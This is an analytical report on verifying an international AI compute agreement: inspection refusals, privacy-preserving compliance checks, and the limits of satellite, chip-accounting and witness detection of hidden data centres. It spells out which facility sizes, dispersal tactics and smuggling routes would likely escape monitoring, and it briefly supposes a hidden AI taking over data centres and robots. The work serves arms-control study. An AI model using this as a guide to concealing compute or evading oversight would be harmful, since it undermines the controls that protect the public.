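Many honest states would refuse open-ended access to their data centres to protect other secrets. A refusal is more suspicious at a site that should hold no such secrets. For example, if a state kept inspectors out of a supposedly empty warehouse with a large new power supply, there would be fewer innocent explanations.

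### Offering a less revealing inspection

A government can learn more from a refusal if it first removes the honest reasons for refusing. American negotiators did something like this in the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles. They gave up on "anytime anywhere" access and proposed continuous inspection at a single Soviet missile plant, with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted this because the remaining monitoring was good enough and far less dangerous to their own secrets.

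The table shows how the offer changes the evidence. It starts from a 10% suspicion, and the refusal rates are again illustrations.

| Inspection offered | Cheats who refuse | Honest states who refuse | Suspicion after a refusal | Suspicion after acceptance, before any search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended access | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5.3% |
| Less revealing, still hard to fool | 70% | 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
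| Less revealing, easy to fool | 15% | 10% | 14% | 9.5% |

With the second kind of inspection, both refusal and acceptance become real evidence. The third kind protects secrets just as well but is nearly useless, because cheats have little reason to refuse it. The honest state also has to believe the inspection reveals little. If it suspects the equipment contains a hidden transmitter, it will refuse as before.

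### States that want to be doubted

Some states might refuse even a perfectly discreet inspection because they want to hide the answer. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a small state that can try to acquire advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The big power's leader may be someone who would never attack, someone who would attack regardless, or an opportunist who would attack an unarmed state but generally not an armed one. The small state chooses whether to start a weapons programme and later whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.

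In one stable outcome of this game, the small state always refuses. An unarmed state refuses because an opportunist would attack if it learned the state had no weapons. An armed state refuses because the big power might take an open display of weapons as a sign that the small state's leader is a "crazy" type who would share them with terrorists. Since both refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and an observer learns nothing from it about whether the state has weapons.

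Doubt can also reduce the incentive to arm. Suppose the small state loses 100 if it is attacked, or 50 if it has weapons, and a weapons programme costs 10 and succeeds half the time. Suppose also that when inspectors always publish what they find, an unarmed state faces a 60% chance of attack and an armed one 10%. The state's expected loss is then 60 without weapons and 5 with them. Since the programme succeeds half the time, it reduces the expected loss by 27.5, which is more than its cost of 10, so the state tries to arm.

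If nobody can see the weapons, having them doesn't change the chance of attack. They save the state 50 only if an attack comes, so the programme is worth 25 times the chance of attack, and the state gains from it only if that chance is above 40%. The doubt needs some basis, because opportunists would attack if they knew that no state in this position ever armed.

Baliga and Sjöström conclude that demanding inspections can make a state more likely to arm, and that in some cases both sides do better without inspections. They also find that ambiguity about whether the small state is armed sometimes hurts that state, because some opportunists wrongly guess that it is unarmed and attack. Under an AI agreement, ambiguity would also add to the fear that leads rivals to start their own covert projects.

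Baliga and Sjöström give Saddam as an example. They cite a 2006 account of his regime, which says he told his inner circle that Iraq had no banned weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Beware of Dog*, an essay in a student journal, cites his FBI interrogations as support for this and says he could have been bluffing to deter Iran.

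The evidence from those interrogations is less clear than it seems. In June 2004 Saddam told his interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the US response to his refusal of inspectors. He thought the inspectors would have shown Iran where to do the most damage. A leader bluffing about weapons might say this, but so might one protecting ordinary military secrets. Saddam was also a prisoner with a reputation to protect, which may have influenced what he said.

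Other evidence counts against a bluff, at least one aimed at Washington. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that Saddam believed the Americans must already know the state of his weapons programmes. Iraq also publicly denied having such weapons, and let inspectors back in when threatened with invasion. Coe and Vaynman reject the Iranian explanation, citing research that found no evidence for it and ample evidence against it. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of attempts to coerce Iraq, argues that Iraq also had less motive to open up because the United States could not credibly promise to stop punishing it if it complied.

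Self-protection seems a more likely motive for Saddam's refusal than bluffing, though he may have had both. Either motive would lead a state without weapons to refuse inspection, but the remedies differ. A discreet inspection would help a state that is protecting other secrets, but not one that is bluffing. A state that expects punishment whatever inspectors find first needs a believable promise that it won't be punished if they find nothing.

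### Checks that reveal compliance and little else

The proposed equivalent of the missile sensor for AI is a computer program that examines secret records and reports only whether they comply with the rules. A human inspector doing the same job couldn't promise to forget what he saw. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that both sides could inspect the program in full before it ran.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes one design for use between hostile states. Network taps in a declared data centre record the traffic between its machines. The operator keeps the recordings, and the inspecting side receives only a hash of each one, a short string of characters computed from the data. Nobody can reconstruct a recording from its hash, but any later change to the recording would produce a different hash.

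The inspecting side then picks some hashes at random, and the operator must give the matching recordings to a sealed set of computers. The computers check the hashes, rerun the work and compare the results with what the operator reported. They release only the facts both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether a job was training or ordinary use of an approved model. The recordings never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

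Random sampling keeps the cost down. If 0.1% of the recorded jobs were forbidden, checking 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Rival governments would have to trust the computers that do the checking. Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya doubts that rivals would ever trust the same chip, so in his design each side relies on processors it made itself, and the results are compared. Guards would still have to watch the building. The governments would also need an agreed procedure for errors, because a random fault can make a hash fail to match, and treating every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

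Some of the parts existed by 2026. Harack reports that recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, a commercial technology that keeps data secret while a computer works on it. In a demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic used such methods to inspect code together and run it on private data from more than one organisation. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks.

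The demonstration shows that the method can work between organisations that want to cooperate, but it is weak evidence about rival states. Harack himself warns against relying on current confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break it. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that a system for data centres was possible within a few years, given serious effort.

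Like other uses of network taps, this works only at declared sites. To check a suspected building elsewhere, inspectors would need another discreet test, perhaps one that showed only whether the building held more than a set number of chips.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley doubts that better technology will simply ease the problem. Analysis that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of compliance data can also find secrets in it. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could extract from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

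He describes the result as a feedback loop. The inspected state restricts its data because it fears what a rival might infer from it. The other side then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. So a stronger monitor can reduce the chance of agreement.

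In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the access a monitor needs and the access the inspected state can safely give. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the monitor needs 40 units of access and the state can safely give 50. Better analysis would make a deal easier if it cut these figures to 30 and 45, but impossible if it cut them to 30 and 25. Daley shows how the second result could happen, but not that it is more likely than the first.

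The Cold War offers some grounds for optimism. Coe and Vaynman attribute the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles partly to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without on-site inspections. But satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, so an agreement limiting that computing would still require access to the site.

Harack made the main technical argument on the other side four months before Daley's article. If both parties can read the checking program line by line, they can limit what it discloses, however clever the analyst who receives the answer. Cankaya's design also partly addresses the worry about future tools, because the rival never holds the underlying data. Some information could still leak. For example, the number and timing of the hashes might reveal how busy a data centre was, unless the system sent them at a constant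 rate.

Daley accepts part of this reply. He proposes that agreements require "filterability", meaning the monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the other side collected and kept. He thinks it is still a conjecture that anyone can achieve this against a determined state. He also points out that no safeguard in an agreement limits what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

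Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding the problem by regulating how states use AI instead of what they build. Governments would then need to observe only the effects of a state's actions, but they couldn't respond until the harm was done.

Daley would rather have rival experts test proposed systems together before negotiations begin, to measure what the systems detect and what information they leak. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, and its methods later became part of the test-ban treaty. That work took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

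## How large an AI project could stay hidden?

A government that can't send inspectors everywhere has to look for undeclared projects from outside. It can search for the buildings, account for the chips, or learn from the people involved. A project the size of a leading AI company's would be hard to hide from all three methods, but a few chips in an office basement would probably go undetected.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected if the owner isn't trying to hide them. If the owner is, they think nobody can yet rule out a facility of up to 100,000. Even 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's proposed limit for a training run in about three days.

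### Buildings, cooling and power

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An H100 chip and its supporting machinery need roughly 1 kW, so 10,000 of them draw about 10 MW day and night, which is as much as 8,000 American homes use.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
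| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large banks of outdoor equipment | Heavy industry, large cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, big hospitals, university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor units | Millions of ordinary commercial buildings |

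A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. It would probably need cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. They conclude that an array of tall towers would look out of place beside a building as small as this facility.

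A tower alone would be a weak clue, though. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so 3% is still well over 100,000. Analysts would have to look for towers that are much too large for the building next to them.

A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually uses an air-cooled chiller, a long metal box on the roof or a concrete pad, of the same kind that hospitals and hotels use. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units resemble the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

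The type of cooling is a less reliable guide than this sequence suggests. The enormous OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, also has air-cooled chillers, according to Epoch AI, which identified them by counting 24 fans on each unit in images with pixels of 30 cm or less. The number of chillers distinguishes that site from a hotel. Epoch also says that some cooling methods leave no clear trace outside the building, though it considers them rare in modern AI data centres.

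Finding a site is also easier than measuring its capacity. TechSpot reports that Epoch's capacity estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed, so a site estimated at 10 MW might actually be 5 MW or 20 MW.

Electricity records provide a partly independent check, because a data centre's power draw hardly changes between day and night, while most buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 100 kW. Smelters, paper mills and cold stores also run around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

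The number of candidate sites determines whether inspectors can follow up every lead. If one team can visit 200 sites a year, seven teams could check 1,325 sites in a year, but 30,000 sites would need 150 teams, and there are too many buildings with a 100 kW load to visit them all.

The suspected state controls much of this evidence. Its utilities hold the electricity records, and a facility that generates its own power may not appear in them. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace to them. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, which is why most proposals start with them.

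Even a good photograph may not reveal what a building contains. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 uranium centrifuges at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that satellites had photographed for decades. Outside analysts had pictures of the building but had not realised that it held centrifuges.

All these limits depend on power, so the figures in H100-equivalents are less permanent than they look. If a newer chip does twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The amount of computing that satellites can miss will therefore grow with each generation of chips, unless the analysis improves as quickly.

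### The test behind the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the program found, so its perfect score is hard to interpret. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% if there were 10 sites, but only about 3% if there were 100.

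Four misses are also too few to show that satellites can't find small sites. A program that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. And since the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s), the program could start to fail anywhere in that range.

The test may overstate how well the program would find a deliberately hidden site. Clymer had to score it on data centres that people had already identified, and few of those would have been disguised. False alarms also matter, because in a country with 500,000 large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give analysts 5,000 innocent sites to investigate.

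However, Clymer's program is one early attempt, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more effort could reveal smaller sites. Analysts would also combine images with other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on building permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as one independent check among several.

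### Following the chips

If analysts know how much computing hardware the world's factories have produced and who owns most of it, a hidden cluster can't be larger than the amount they can't account for.

The 20.2 million "chips" in Koopmanschap and Barten's account are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. One newer chip can equal several H100s, so the number of physical chips may differ.

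| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that Epoch names | 15.7 million | 78% |
| China, not broken down by company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the total. Epoch AI does not have a full breakdown of the "Other" category, but it knows what kinds of owner are in it. It lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, the largest of which is CoreWeave, whose 850 MW of active capacity could support 850,000 H100-equivalents at 1 kW per H100. The category also includes national AI projects, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and seem to belong mostly to companies.

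So an unattributed chip isn't necessarily a hidden one, and its owner may even advertise the data centre on its website.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is less certain than it looks because production figures are uncertain too. Epoch estimates that the chips Google designed for itself amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range of 1.4 million, for one company's chips, is larger than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be left over. Subtracting one large estimate from another therefore can't reliably reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000.

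Inspectors could do better than Epoch AI, which has to rely mainly on analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures. A treaty could require factories and their customers to hand over production and delivery records.

### Chips with an owner but no address

A verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Open-source researchers have located much less of the world's compute than they have traced to owners, though the share they have located is rising.

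*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, covering an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputers. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the 15 million that manufacturers had delivered. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

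TechSpot described the 15% as the share held by a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities, but it was the share that Epoch had found. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the figure correctly but apply it to the later total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The 2.5 million that Epoch had found would be only about 12% of that total.

Most of the other 56% of compute is probably in data centres that Epoch hasn't catalogued yet, rather than hidden. Epoch began with the largest sites, so we can infer little about smaller ones from its progress. Even if total compute were only 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 86 sites with 44% of it would average more than 100,000 each. A complete list of sites that large would not rule out a covert project of 10,000.

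### What smuggling reveals about the accounts

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have been evading them for years. This smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of how well outsiders can track chips that someone is trying to move secretly.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, or about 45% of the smuggled compute on the median estimate and less than 20% on the highest. These shares are rough because Epoch extrapolated the total from incomplete evidence.

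Smuggled chips may be running in ordinary commercial data centres that satellites can see, because their buyers broke American rules but had no AI treaty to evade. If China joined an agreement, it could declare these chips. If it left them off its list, other governments would have no reliable sales records to challenge the omission.

Smuggling also weakens the idea that a hidden cluster can't be larger than the amount of unattributed compute. Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, close to the 1.12 million that the ownership count attributes to China. The smuggled chips may therefore be counted under "Other", or under a company that bought them and passed them on. In the second case, some compute that analysts believe they have traced is somewhere else.

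HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, describes a secret campaign by China's Ministry of State Security to help Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. Security officials in Asia, Europe and the United States told the newspaper that the minister had set up a special team that reports directly to him. If this is accurate, a covert Chinese AI project could draw on an existing procurement network, though a network for supplying companies is not evidence that such a project exists.

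### People who might talk

A project needs people who know what it is for, and any of them could reveal it. If each of n people has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table gives results for some illustrative values.

| Chance per person per year | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
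| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests how low q can be in a closed society. If Biopreparat had an average of 30,000 staff during the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it produced one decisive witness in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. But most employees knew little about the programme as a whole, so the rate among those who understood it must have been higher.

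The rate would probably be even higher for AI researchers, since many have worked or studied abroad and some believe the technology could kill everyone. But a state would vet the staff of a covert project, so a q measured in open companies would be too high for that staff.

Punishment lowers q for everyone at once. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs of its secret plutonium plant to The Sunday Times in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him from Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. His evidence was valuable because other methods hadn't exposed the plant. American spy planes had photographed the site in the late 1950s, and American scientists had visited it repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant, which was underground. Vanunu spoke only after he had left his job and Israel. Pasechnik also waited until he was abroad, on a trip to Paris.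 States that punish disclosure often also control travel, and a witness who can't leave may have no safe way to speak.

Verifiers could ask people directly, but fear affects interviews too. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews and that only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq had no stockpiles to reveal, so the others' reluctance was better evidence of what they feared might happen to them than of hidden weapons.

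An offer of asylum for witnesses and their families would make talking safer. It would also attract people with invented stories like Curveball's.

### People who disappear

Outsiders can also notice when experts stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

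A similar watch on AI researchers might work because few people lead the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A researcher on MIRI's Technical Governance Team guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 people stopped working on it. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 500 named people, for example by interviewing them regularly and checking where they work.

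The list would be least useful against a state with a strong AI industry. Such a state could recruit able graduates before they became well known, and many of its experts already work for the government or for companies that no longer publish their best methods. A project might also need fewer experts than expected if it only reproduced published research or if AI systems did more of the work.

Small facilities need fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these facilities also leave fewer permits, sales records and job advertisements, so human and documentary evidence becomes scarce at about the same facility size as physical signs do. A verifier therefore can't count on people to expose the projects that satellites miss.

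### Many small sites instead of one

The physical limits apply to each building separately, so a project spread over many small sites might stay below them even if it were large overall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become more of a problem as developers learn to train models over slow connections between sites.

But dispersal doesn't reduce the number of chips missing from the accounts, and every extra site adds another chance of discovery. If each of 100 sites had an independent 3% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 95%. Under MIRI's draft agreement, even one undeclared site with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that it was part of a larger project.

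The MIRI researcher also considers a project that pools large numbers of gaming chips, which the accounts of AI hardware leave out. He thinks others would probably notice purchases on that scale. This is plausible for a sudden bulk order but less certain for a state that already has millions of such chips in shops, schools and homes.

### How much could a state hide?

The same researcher guesses that a total of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored after governments had carried out the searches MIRI proposes, but he says nobody knows.

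The AI Futures Project modelled a narrower case for its Plan A scenario. It assumed that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before a deal takes effect, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the monitoring. It estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

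The table lists these figures with the others. All the shares are of the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, except the AI Futures Project's, which is of the scenario's stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmonitored chips, MIRI researcher | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% | One expert's guess |
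| Chinese diversion, AI Futures Project | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% | Model with a year's preparation |
| Concealed facility that nobody can rule out, Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 | 0.05–0.5% | Limits of physical detection |
| Largest hidden cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million | 5% | Chips with no known owner |
| Chips smuggled to China, Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.4–8% | Court cases, reporting and extrapolation |

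The first two ranges are similar as shares but measure different things. The MIRI figure covers every unmonitored chip in the countries that join, including forgotten ones and those scattered among many owners, so the largest single project would be smaller than that total. The AI Futures figure covers one determined state. It also depends on requiring unambiguous proof, and the United States might have strong suspicions long before it had that.

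If a verifier always kept the hidden share of compute below 1%, a hidden project could have up to about 200,000 H100-equivalents today, but 2 million with the scenario's 2029 stock. A smaller share of a larger total can still support a more capable project, so governments that want to limit hidden compute have a reason to start tracking chips early.

Neither estimate of diversion has been tested in practice, and the smuggling record suggests that both could be too low. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world total, more than twice the top of the AI Futures range. This comparison is harsh on the two estimates, because American officials had no right to inspect sites inside China and the smugglers didn't have to hide the finished data centres from treaty inspectors. Still, both estimates assume that governments will enforce their rules well, and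 governments have not enforced the chip export controls well so far.

Other considerations suggest that a hidden project would be smaller. In one branch of Plan A, China has a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and a member of the AI Futures team thinks that others would very probably detect one of that size in time. The model's range concerns what China could divert at the beginning, when the search has just started. The MIRI researcher adds that hidden chips will wear out. If 5% failed each year and tracking prevented any replacement, a stock of 100,000 would fall to about 60,000 after ten years. Nobody has good figures for how long the chips last.

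A million H100s in one place would draw about 1 GW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and would be very hard to disguise. A government could reasonably be confident today that no rival had a secret site of that size. It could have some confidence that no rival had a secret site with 100,000 H100s, but very little for one with 1,000. For a single site, physical evidence therefore gives a tighter limit than chip accounts do. For a project spread over several sites, the government would have to rely on chip accounts, which are still too uncertain to exclude several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

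### What intelligence agencies may know

All these estimates come from people outside the intelligence services, who can't say how much secret methods add. The difference could be large. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an underground uranium enrichment plant near Qom. Their agencies had known about the site for several years, while the public record showed almost nothing.

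The agencies have also missed large programmes, as they did in Iraq before 1991, and some of their usual tools are poorly suited to finding AI projects. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the building's internal network, so intercepting outside communications may reveal little. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites but have to be close to them, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

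The Institute for Progress has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop and use ways to monitor AI compute without other states' cooperation. This suggests that the agencies' current methods are incomplete, though a think tank wouldn't necessarily know about the best ones. An agency that could find a site with 1,000 chips would have good reason to keep that secret, because revealing it would help a cheating state avoid detection. For now, a state considering a hidden project would have to guess how good the agencies are.

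## What could a hidden project achieve, and when does a clean finding expire?

The danger of a hidden cluster depends on what its owner could train or run on it. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a site with 10,000 of them would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. It would need about four years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for training xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025.

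| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days | 2 months |

The same search can therefore be enough for one agreement and useless for another. Suppose inspectors could find every site with 10,000 chips but none with 1,000. If the agreement's ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, a missed 1,000-chip site could exceed it within a month. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need 79 years.

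The table covers only the final training run. Developers also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, so a real project would take longer. But nobody would train one model for four years while methods were improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the owner of 10,000 chips could wait 16 months, train for 11, and finish in 27 months instead of 48.

### Would a hidden project fall behind?

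In one branch of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal developers use about 100 million for AI research, 200 times as many. The hidden project falls far behind. One reader calculated from the scenario's dates that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The pause began only about a year before an unrestrained race would have reached superintelligence, so the reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

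A simple model shows how this could happen. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the speed of research is proportional to the compute used for it, raised to a power ε, and sets ε at 0.5. Quadrupling the compute then only doubles the speed, and 200 times the compute makes research about 14 times as fast. So

years a hidden project needs for one year of legal progress = (legal research compute / hidden research compute)^ε

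| Hidden H100-equivalents | Legal research compute | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 5 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| 3 million | 100 million | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 500,000 | 10 million | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 8 years |

The second row uses a figure from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan. He says the two governments could track down 98.5% of chips. He also reports a calculation that a project with the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The simple model gives that answer only if ε is well above 0.5. Gan assumed his value of ε and did not measure it.

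The third row uses roughly half of today's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group's earlier scenario, projects that the world's stock of compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, so a tenfold increase would take almost three years. A project of 500,000 H100-equivalents is plausible, because smugglers may already have moved more than that into China. If such a project started now, it would lag much less than the one in the scenario.

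The model also assumes that hidden researchers make all their own discoveries, but Plan A would require developers to publish their research, which a hidden project could read. When Gan fits his fuller model to a country six months behind the leader, 81% of that country's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. This figure rests on his assumptions rather than a measurement, but it shows that comparing chips alone could be badly misleading.

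The AI Futures Project replies that governments would steer legal developers towards improving their models with more compute instead of better algorithms. A hidden project could copy a published algorithm but not 100 million chips. Some knowledge, such as huge collections of training tasks or software matched to particular hardware, is also hard to copy from a publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argued in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

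Being behind matters less to a hidden project when legal development pauses, because it has time to catch up. Plan A includes such a pause, lasting five years from 2035. Under a complete halt, a hidden project that made any progress could end up ahead. A member of the AI Futures team thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage in Plan A but might give a large one after a shutdown. By 2040 such a project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

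Another participant in the online discussion thinks Plan A is the riskier of the two. Unless a hidden system could build powerful weapons in a basement, it would need factories, robots and more computers to use its advantage. Outsiders would notice these in a world that had dismantled its AI industry. In Plan A, the hidden system could try to take over existing data centres and robots.

### New ideas need few chips

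*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much hardware researchers need to find better algorithms. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that developers used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the main phase in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. For each innovation, the paper estimates the number of operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

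About half the innovations in the data would have been possible on eight H100s. A researcher at MIRI concludes from the same data that about two-thirds needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours.

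Barnett counted only experiments that appeared in the papers, so he left out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. The hardware speed used to develop a new innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A site of that size would still be hard to find. Researchers who were short of chips might also use them more efficiently than the ones he studied.

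A promising idea still has to work at full scale. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check the code of every run above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips and allow only approved methods, so a hidden project would have to do its large tests on hidden chips. This would slow a team with 16 hidden chips much more than one with 10,000.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect less from small projects. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, but the gain may have been just 20 times for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP. Many improvements help large models far more than small ones. The researchers' own summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes less than 10% of the total gain to most of the innovations they tested, whose benefits were small and did not depend on scale.

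That finding offers little protection against the projects that matter here. A single H100 performs 10^16 operations in 25 seconds, and 16 of them can perform 2 × 10^23 in a year. A site with 10,000 could reach 10^26 in the same time, which is more than enough to benefit from methods that work best at large scale.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of progress with limited compute. DeepSeek trained the model in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A hidden site of that size would fall well below the 10,000-chip limit. But these figures cover only the final training run and not the company's earlier research, so they understate what a project starting from nothing would need.

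### Copied models

A state could avoid the training run by copying somebody else's model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that American AI companies cannot, for cultural and economic reasons, adopt the security this technology demands. A state that stole the weights would have the finished model without performing any of the operations that count toward a compute threshold.

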